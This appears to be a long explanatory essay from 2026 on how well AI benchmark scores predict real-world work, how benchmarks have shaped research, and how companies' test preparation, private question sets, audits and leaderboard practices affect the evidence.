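Import AI (2026) reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fable 5 also held the record on Epoch's index at the time, so the same model ranked first on both measures. But the Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models better software, and part of the improvement since October is due to that software. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after July and may well do better.

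The size of the scores is harder to predict than their order. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, mostly on software tasks. If the same horizon applied to freelance work, and the chance of success fell with task length as in the earlier example (b = 0.6), Opus 4.6 would have completed about 35% of 25-hour projects. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, implies 21%. Opus 4.6 actually completed 4% of the freelance projects. The calculation is rough because the projects vary in length, and METR itself expects horizons to differ greatly between fields. Still, it shows that using a software horizon to predict success at design or animation can produce a large overestimate.

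Even a very high automation rate would leave part of a freelancer's job untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to accompany gains in real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what a client wants and adjust when the client changes their mind halfway through.

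### Trials with programmers and laboratory novices

A randomised trial can test whether AI helps people do their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

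The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026. Its estimate of the increase in completion time was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Its most durable finding is that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

METR (2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

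METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half, and developers hold back half of the second kind, the measured average saving will be 23% instead of 30%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

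A reanalysis supports METR's suspicion about the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on the tasks developers had most reason to hold back, which were those they had expected AI to shorten substantially.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can be good at written biology questions and still be of little help to someone who has never handled the equipment, because a person with good advice can still make mistakes when carrying it out.

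The models may still have helped somewhat. With two groups of about 76 people and success rates near 50%, a difference would need to be about 16 percentage points to reach two standard errors, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Like the first developer trial, this one is a poor guide to current models.

### From mathematics tests to open problems

In mathematics, progress on benchmarks carried over to work that mathematicians care about. GPT-4 could solve hardly any competition problems, and GPT-5 scored only 25% on FrontierMath. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest problems, and has helped solve long-open problems. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture.

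In one of the largest results, an OpenAI system proved that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

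Open problems in mathematics are a good outside check on test scores. Mathematicians chose them long before anyone tested a language model on them, there was no published solution to memorise, and an AI's proof has to meet the same standard as a person's. Someone who predicted from the rising scores in 2025 that AI would soon produce original mathematics would have been right.

Famous successes can't show how often models succeed, because a company could try a thousand open problems, solve ten, and announce only those ten. The discoveries are therefore evidence that models' best work is very good, but hardly any evidence about how poor their worst work is.

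Mathematical research resembles its benchmarks unusually closely, because a conjecture has a definite statement and a correct proof settles it. Success in mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect test gains to carry over to other work with clear goals and reliable checks, such as finding faults in software, but a much weaker reason to expect them to carry over to graphic design. Even within mathematics, somebody still has to decide which questions are worth asking and help other people understand the answers.

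### Why scores and work diverge

Both kinds of trial with people used AI from 2025, so the age of the models explains part of the gap in those trials. It can't explain Epoch's November result, which tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the newest models available at the time.

Slow adoption better explains a different gap, between what AI can do and its effect on the economy. A firm can't benefit from a model it hasn't bought, and Kan and colleagues think that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. But adoption is growing quickly. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and METR had trouble finding developers willing to work without it. Slow adoption also can't explain why a model fails a task it attempted, as in Epoch's tests and the Remote Labor Index.

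Missing context probably matters more. An employee with ten years on a project knows many things that nobody has written down, so they are missing from the files a model starts with. Epoch tried to make the comparison fairer by giving the models what a new employee would have. But a new employee can usually ask questions and learn from a rejected first draft, while the models had one attempt and no help. Better context would not have fixed everything, because Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics and still missed what they had in common.

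The best-supported explanation for the gap between test scores and performance on real work is that benchmark creators prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues list this as one reason, along with training aimed at particular benchmarks, and both their own results and the success in mathematics fit it. Results from the video game Slay the Spire suggest that long, complicated tasks are not the main obstacle. The game requires a long series of connected decisions, and Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. The game defines exactly what counts as winning, whereas Astra had no comparable signal that its pilot experiment was badly designed. Even in the game, Astra wins only 17% of runs at the hardest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

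Thresholds can widen the gap further. Suppose an employer accepts work only if it meets ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

Going from 65% to 90% is a large improvement on the rubric, but the employer would still reject about two-thirds of the work. The much smaller step from 90% to 98% would more than double the share the employer accepts. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, but the same thing can happen whenever one serious mistake makes a piece of work unusable. This could help explain why benchmark scores rise for years with little visible effect on a job, and why the job may then change quickly.

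Work that only partly succeeds can still be useful. If a report takes eight hours to write, a model's failed draft saves three hours when an employee can check and repair it in five, but wastes two when checking and repair take ten. Pass rates such as the one in the Remote Labor Index don't measure this difference, so they can understate how useful a model is to someone who is good at spotting its mistakes. They can also make a small lead in capability look very large or very small. A five-point lead on Epoch's index could decide whether an employer accepts most of a model's work on tasks it can almost do, but make no visible difference on tasks where it is still far from the standard.

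## How benchmarks steer research, and what that does to the evidence

Researchers build careers on good benchmark results and companies advertise them, so since the 1980s both have adjusted their work to get higher scores. This makes scores harder to interpret, because a rising score may partly reflect those adjustments rather than general ability.

### How shared tests took over

For about thirty years, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency and the main American funder of AI research, hardly tested the results of the work it funded. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how the agency gave a few elite universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. In the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history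 that DARPA commissioned, the managers relied on clues such as a speaker's nervousness and sweating.

In 1985 a programme manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would write programs to transcribe speech, and the team whose program got the most words right on recordings it had never processed would win the grant. Teams also had to share their methods. This became the common task framework, in which everyone trains on the same public data, and a neutral scorer holds back the test data and ranks the entrants by a single number.

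The first competition, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed hand-written rules about language, and the company BBN's program used a statistical method that learned from data. Linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better. BBN won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams taking part, the statistical approach won decisively.

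Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) suggests that the 1987 result helped cause the "AI winter", a long slump in funding. Koch and Peterson say the slump came first and treat benchmarks as a response to it. Their order fits the dates better, at least for speech recognition, which had been short of money since about 1970.

In 1987, a doctoral student named David Aha put the UCI Machine Learning Repository online, a collection of datasets that anyone could use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, credits the repository with helping to make it normal to train a program on one set of data and test it on another.

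The most influential result came from ImageNet, whose annual contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In the first two years, the lowest error rate was 25.8%, and no entry used deep learning, in which systems are built from many layers of simple connected units. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 almost every entry used deep learning.

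Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, except that AlexNet's creators used graphics cards to train a version with 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Dotan and Milli (2019) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that one Swiss team had already used deep learning to win four computer vision contests in the 16 months before AlexNet, with much less effect on the field.

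Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size made it more important. Its 2010 contest had about 1.46 million images, compared with fewer than 20,000 in the best-established rival contest. Some methods work better with small datasets and others with huge ones, so dataset size can determine which method wins. After 2012, researchers increasingly judged methods under conditions that suit deep learning, with plenty of data and computing power. The computing power used to train leading systems went from doubling every two years to doubling about every three and a half months.

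### Which problems and methods get attention

The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a dataset implicitly determines which problem researchers end up solving. For example, someone who sets out to make computers recognise objects may spend years teaching them to tell apart the dog breeds in ImageNet.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far research had concentrated on a few datasets. It used Papers With Code, an online catalogue of research, to calculate a Gini coefficient for each of 133 types of task. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the available datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median in 2020 was 0.6, which is the coefficient when one dataset appears in 70 papers and three others in 10 each. By then, the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age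 of each research community.

More than half of the 43,140 uses of datasets in the study involved datasets from twelve institutions. Researchers also borrowed heavily from other fields' datasets, and only about 7% of papers on generating images tested their systems on datasets made for that purpose. Language research differed in having more datasets of its own and no clear rise in concentration. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a later analysis of the same catalogue, still found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%.

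Some concentration on a few benchmarks is useful because researchers can't compare methods without a common test, and large datasets are expensive to build. But thousands of papers reporting progress on the same few benchmarks may provide much less independent evidence than readers would expect from so many papers.

These figures describe the field before ChatGPT. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) looks at the benchmarks that developers highlight for more recent models. Many are supposed to measure general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science, engineering and especially mathematics. A company that chooses its research goals from these benchmarks will put more effort into mathematics than into subjects like history, and its announcements will make the model look more general than the evidence shows.

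Benchmarks also affect which methods researchers can publish. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main conferences. Papers used to include learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final scores largely replaced these curves. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) complain that computational linguistics has become obsessed with such tables.

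For researchers whose careers depend on record scores, the safest plan is to make small improvements to the best existing method. Koch and Peterson estimate that publications on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat through 2018. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. Corporate funding also encouraged it, because making models bigger was a more predictable investment for a company than looking for a new idea. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent more than $6 billion.

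This history shows that benchmarks helped one approach dominate, but it doesn't show that the approach was the wrong one. Rival methods may have faded because they didn't work as well. Koch and Peterson themselves say that the field's most dramatic progress came after outsiders began setting its goals, and largely because they did. Their history stops in 2021, and deep learning has since solved open problems in mathematics that were not in any benchmark. We don't know whether the neglected methods would have led to systems that are easier to understand or need less data.

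Dotan and Milli object that calling one method "better" involves a choice of values. Ranking methods by accuracy alone favours whoever can afford the most computing power, and gives no credit for using less electricity or personal data. This is a good reason not to equate higher scores with progress in every sense. It has less force against a claim about capability, since a model that uses a vast amount of electricity to solve a problem has still solved it.

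### What companies train for

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that some companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. Companies can also create training material that resembles a test without copying it.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that operate a computer by typing commands. The team compared every task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks to look for copies and close paraphrases, which helps to rule out memorised answers. But a model trained on hundreds of command-line tasks will probably do better on a command-line benchmark than an equally able model without that practice, even if none of the benchmark's questions appeared in its training data.

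A company can also use a different model for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" in this way. Each score may have been correct, but no single model achieved all of them.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a simple version, a model's score is its general ability plus skills that help only on that test. Suppose model A has a general ability of 60 and model B has 50. Each starts with 5 points of test-specific skill, and preparing for the test raises this to 20.

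| | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer prepares | 65 | 55 |
| Both prepare | 80 | 70 |
| Only B's developer prepares | 65 | 70 |

Suppose model A would score ten points higher than model B on a benchmark if neither developer prepared for it, and that preparing adds 15 points to a model's score without improving its general ability. If both developers prepare, A still leads by ten points, but comparing the scores with last year's overstates general progress by 15 points. If only B's developer prepares, B leads by five points, so the ranking is wrong as well. Goodhart's law can therefore distort claims about progress even when it doesn't change which model ranks higher. In practice, preparation may also improve general ability, which makes it hard to tell how much of a score reflects general ability and how much reflects preparation for the test.

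### Reusing the same test

Statisticians have traditionally advised researchers to lock test data away and use it once. Otherwise, they may pick a program that did well by luck. If 1,000 programs guess the answers to 100 true-or-false questions, the best will typically get about 66% right. With 10,000 questions, the best will get less than 52%.

AI researchers ignored the advice against reusing tests and put theirs online, where thousands of people tried one program after another on the same questions. Scores on ImageNet, where reuse should have had a clear effect, fell when other researchers rebuilt its test with new photographs, but the models kept their order. If reuse had caused the fall, models that owed more of their score to repeated attempts at the old test should have lost more than others, changing the order. A more likely cause is that the new photographs were slightly harder.

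The replication shows that the rankings did not depend on particular photographs. It provides little evidence about whether the skill extended beyond sorting photographs, because the new photographs tested the same kind of task. A model trained specifically to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories would have done well on both versions.

### Training for the kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested how much this second kind of preparation matters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They compared language models trained before November 2023 with models trained later, 56 in all. Around that time, developers began to report adding questions and answers to their training text, or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

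Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same additional material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each test, which could easily be chance. The older models had improved much more from the additional training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

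Leaked questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers changed the format of the tests. On two other benchmarks, the model doesn't see a list of options, and the tester checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no lead on these. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. On MMLU, removing the list of options reduced their lead to less than one point. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests rather than more knowledgeable.

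Training models on practice questions also changed comparisons between developers. Without it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and a third family, Pythia, did no better than guessing on MMLU. With it, all three scored about the same for a given amount of computing power. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in large models also depended on this training. Models normally began to beat chance on MMLU at about the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but after 64,000 practice questions they did so at about the size of the 410-million-parameter one.

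The researchers estimate that, without this correction, improvement since November 2023 looked about six times as large as it really was on MMLU, and about five times as large on GSM8K. These estimates cover only progress at a fixed amount of computing power, so a company could still have made a much more capable model by training a much bigger one.

As a remedy, the researchers want testers to give every model the same preparation instead of trying to stop developers from practising. They take the idea from sport. Runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way for athletes to prepare.

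However, scores adjusted for equal preparation show what models can do after the same training. Suppose one student has studied mathematics for a year and another hasn't. Giving both an intensive course before an exam could bring them to the same level, but it wouldn't show that they were equally good at mathematics before the course. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems probably teaches a model some real mathematics as well as the format of a test, and a customer who uses the model as it comes may care more about the unadjusted scores.

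### Evidence on newer models

The 56 models had at most 70 billion parameters and came out before the reasoning models that now lead most benchmarks. The researchers found similar results for 36 chat models and for five harder benchmarks, including GPQA. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on the leading closed models because they can't retrain them all in the same way. The results therefore don't show that five-sixths of recent progress is also an illusion, but preparation may well still matter, since developers now train much more deliberately for particular kinds of tasks.

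More recently, *Soft Contamination* examined what happens when a model trains on questions with the same content as a benchmark's but different wording. Models improve on the matching benchmark questions and also on others of the same kind that had no counterpart in the training data. The paper calls this second improvement shallow generalisation. Such training can therefore improve a model's performance even on questions the benchmark's creators have kept secret.

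*GDPevo* (2026) tries to make its training tasks neither too similar to its test tasks nor too different from them. The benchmark has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing, all set in the same simulated business. The training tasks each contain some of the business's rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. *GDPevo* warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test, a better score may only show that the model copied a template. If the training tasks have nothing in common with the test, a model's failure to improve is equally uninformative, because there was nothing useful to learn.

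Another approach is to keep adding questions that current models get wrong, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. But *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

### A useful mistake or a concentration of power

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he writes that they grew out of little more than common sense and that, by the usual rules of statistics, they shouldn't have worked. Yet they drove progress, most clearly with ImageNet. Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models. Researchers choosing which of two methods to build on don't need an accurate estimate of how good either one is.

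This view affects how a benchmark creator should spend a labeling budget. Suppose the creator can pay for 3,000 labels from people who sometimes make mistakes. Having three people label each of 1,000 pictures would give a more accurate answer key, but Hardt's group found that getting one label for each of 3,000 pictures is best for comparing models. Wrong labels lower every model's score, while more pictures reduce the chance that the worse model comes out ahead by luck.

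*The Benchmark Trap*, by Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft, is about who benefits from the competition. High scores bring prestige, citations and investment, which increasingly go to a few rich companies as the cost of competing rises. Other researchers have to work towards goals they did not choose. Someone who builds a good system for a language with few speakers may get little recognition, because the most prominent leaderboards mostly test English. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to call this a structural injustice, a harm that can arise from many people's ordinary, well-meant choices. They consider it avoidable because the largest companies could change the system.

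Hardt largely accepts this case. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* grants that benchmarks perpetuate social biases and give large technology companies a structural advantage. But Branford and Kraft think many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders from taking part, while Hardt thinks the rankings have scientific value.

Hardt's side of this argument fits the history better, at least up to 2012. Benchmarks let BBN's engineers beat a method that linguists preferred, and let AlexNet's creators beat the established approaches to computer vision. Before shared tests, money went to a small circle of insiders who helped DARPA plan its spending. Open competition with a neutral scorer reduced their influence over funding.

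Branford and Kraft's case is stronger today. Hardly anyone outside a large company can now train a model that would top a major leaderboard, so a newcomer can't prove a good idea the way AlexNet's creators did. Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner also weakens the defence based on rankings, because it showed that unequal preparation was enough to make one family of models look better than another. ImageNet's rankings held up when the photographs changed, but that doesn't show whether rankings hold up when only some developers have practised for the task.

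### When a targeted score is still informative

Comparing models on a benchmark mainly requires that their developers prepared for it to a similar extent. If two companies have both trained intensively for programming tests, those tests can still show which company's model is better at such problems. The comparison would be unfair to a third company that had concentrated on translation.

A claim that AI has become more capable over time needs a different check, because preparing for the tests can raise every score at once. The best evidence is improvement on tasks the developers weren't targeting. If a company trains a model on command-line tasks and its score on them rises by 20 points, the model's results on drafting contracts and reading medical scans help show whether it learned anything broader. The proofs of open conjectures are encouraging because they went well beyond the problems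 with known answers that developers had trained for, though they were still within mathematics.

Breadth makes a score harder to inflate because a company has to prepare for many kinds of work, but a rich company could still train a model for each kind separately. Whether the result would count as general ability depends on the definition. A model trained on all the main tasks in 44 occupations would be very general for an employer who needed those tasks done, but not in Chollet's sense if it needed as much training again for a forty-fifth.

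New tests are therefore most informative when developers haven't had time to prepare for them and older scores don't already predict the results. Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, recommend choosing benchmarks whose scores are hard to predict from existing scores, so that AI systems built to help scientists don't all develop in the same direction. Such a benchmark can expose a weakness that a general index hides. But unpredictable scores may also come from a noisy or badly chosen test, so a benchmark's creators would still have to show that it measures an ability people care about.

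## Keeping the tests sound: private questions, audits and open records

Many test-makers keep their questions secret so that developers can't prepare for them as easily. Outsiders then have to rely on scores from questions they can't read. Audits, leaderboard rules and published records of models' answers can give outsiders better reasons to trust the scores.

### Private questions

A held-out set is a group of questions, or sometimes only the answers, that a test-maker keeps from developers and the public. Test-makers do this to prevent contamination, since a model can't memorise questions or answers its developer never had. The test-maker usually runs the models itself and publishes only the scores.

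The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each get a quarter of the weight. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, is the first to put most of the weight, 60%, on private tests or held-out answers. Artificial Analysis had already given such tests more weight in an interim version in September, in order "to prevent gaming".

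Five of the nine benchmarks are private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Three carry 15% of the weight each. AA-Briefcase gives models long office projects with thousands of files, FrontierCode 2.0 has them change real software, and AA-Omniscience tests their knowledge with 3,000 questions. The other two are a set of research-level physics problems (10%) and a test of automating office software (5%).

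The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the index and 12 points behind in version 5. The private tests can't fully explain the change, even if developers of open-weight models had been training for the public ones, because the gap was widest on two public benchmarks, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Version 5 also has harder tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index.

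Changing the tests this often makes scores from different versions hard to compare. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 58 on version 5 can't readily be compared with version 4 scores. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one scale.

Private questions can also leak when testers use them. A closed model runs on its company's computers, so a tester has to send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them for training. ARC Prize's competition avoids this by requiring programs to run offline, but that rules out the closed models most people want to know about.

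For those models, ARC Prize verifies scores by running the tests itself on games it has not published. This prevents a company from reporting only its best run or misscoring its own results. Verification doesn't settle which test setup is appropriate, though. GPT-6.2 Astra's verified score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

### The errors that secrecy hides

The main drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't check them for errors, as FrontierMath shows. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, which typically take a researcher several hours each, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that most of the flags were probably valid.

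A human review followed. On June 12 Epoch AI released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Errors on this scale can distort claims about progress. GPT-5 scored 25% on the old version in 2025. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, but were otherwise no harder than the rest, GPT-5 would have scored about 38% if they had been corrected. Someone who compares its 25% with a newer model's score on the corrected version will mistake part of the gain from the corrections for progress in AI.

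Outsiders could have found some of these errors much sooner if they had been able to read the problems. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, is public, so two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder could check it without permission. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found that the official answer was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed ones. But MMLU had been in wide use for years by then, so publishing questions lets others find mistakes but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for them.

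Test-makers can reduce the conflict between keeping questions private and letting outsiders check them by publishing a sample. Artificial Analysis has released a public subset of AA-Omniscience, chosen so that models do about equally well on it and on the private questions. Outsiders can inspect the sample for errors, and test-makers can use it to detect contamination. Suppose a model scores 75% on 300 public questions and 60% on 300 private ones. The standard error of the difference is just under 4 points, so a 15-point gap would be strong evidence that the model had learned the public questions.

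The public sample has to be large enough for this to work. FrontierMath has only twelve public problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 14 points, so even a large gap between its public and private scores could be due to chance. Twelve problems are also too few for outsiders to estimate reliably how many of the other 326 contain errors.

Some organizations may have access to a benchmark's private questions. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems, which raises concerns about the benchmark's independence as well as its secrecy.

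### Audits

An auditor can examine private questions without publishing them. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an auditing initiative meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It grades a benchmark "Verified" or "Flawed", or reports that there is not enough information for a verdict.

According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI graded one benchmark in an October batch as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to grade another four. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but it is notable that half could not be graded. The lack of a grade doesn't mean those four are probably sound, because missing documentation also makes errors harder for others to notice.

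A single grade also doesn't show how much a flaw matters, since a few errors in the answer key mainly affect comparisons between models near the top of the scale. To judge a claim about progress, readers need to know how many questions are faulty and whether correcting them changes the ranking.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken, so even a perfect programmer might score only around 70%. OpenAI used AI agents to review the tasks under human supervision, and also had people annotate them. It had published a similar finding about SWE-bench Verified five months earlier.

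A developer that audits a test has an interest in the result, because it can blame its models' failures on broken tasks. But developers also have the most experience watching models fail, and others can check their findings when the tasks are public.

Careful auditing takes a lot of time. *Terminal-Bench 2* tasks each received an average of three hours of human review, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a post whose author audited the benchmark with a language model. At that rate, checking 1,000 tasks would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Even experts can write flawed tests. The post describes a programming benchmark by olympiad medallists whose public test cases let some incorrect solutions pass.

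Language models greatly reduce the work of a first pass, and both Epoch AI and OpenAI used them. They can't replace human reviewers yet. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer was right in 61 of the disputed cases, so replacing the official answers with the models' answers would have introduced new mistakes. A model may also agree with a wrong official answer because it learned that answer in training, and an audit that looks for disagreement will then miss the error.

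### Publishing the best of several tries

A leaderboard can mislead even when the benchmark's questions are perfect, if companies can choose which scores appear. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, where anyone can type a question, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

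"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use.

Choosing the best score inflates it even if the versions are equally good, because the winner was usually lucky with its votes. The Arena's scale works like a chess rating, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of the score is about 6 points with 3,000 votes and about 20 with 300. The table shows how much a company can expect its best score to exceed the true value.

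| Equal versions tested | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each | Expected gain with 300 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 31 |
| 27 | 13 | 40 |

Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a simulation. Luck alone would produce a gain that large only if each score had a standard error of about 65 points, which implies fewer than 30 votes per version. With more votes, most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

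If voters really do prefer one version, releasing it isn't misleading, provided customers get the same version. If it was only lucky, its score should fall when new people vote on it. A leaderboard can remove most of the luck by using one set of votes to pick the version and a new set to calculate its published score.

The Arena's operators replied that any company may submit models for testing, so a company that submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. Equal access would make comparisons between companies fairer, but companies could still inflate their scores by publishing only their best result. If every company tested 27 versions this year after testing one last year, all their scores would rise even if the models hadn't improved.

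Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain on Arena-style questions is not evidence that the model improved at anything else.

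The leaderboard's history was also hard to check. The Arena had officially retired 47 models, but the researchers found that it had stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models without telling the developers. Ratings depend on chains of contests between models, much as Epoch AI's index depends on different models being given the same tests. Removing models weakens the links between old and new ones, which weakens the evidence that newer models are better.

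Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, limit how many versions a company can test at once (they suggest three), retire open and closed models at equal rates, list every model it removes, and choose contests based on where the ranking is most uncertain. The Arena had already promised consistent sampling in December 2024, after some of the same researchers complained, but they still saw disparities afterward.

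Publishing every score is the most useful of these rules because it shows readers how many tries a company had. It might also discourage companies from testing unfinished models, which Singh and colleagues accept can be worthwhile. A limit of three versions is less likely to discourage this testing, but it also removes less of the bias. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of three equally good versions would still gain about 5 points by chance.

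Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. Their figures cover the Arena only up to April 2025. The statistical point applies to any benchmark that lets a developer make many attempts and report only one result, including tests a company runs on its own computers, where nobody else can count the attempts.

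### Item-level records

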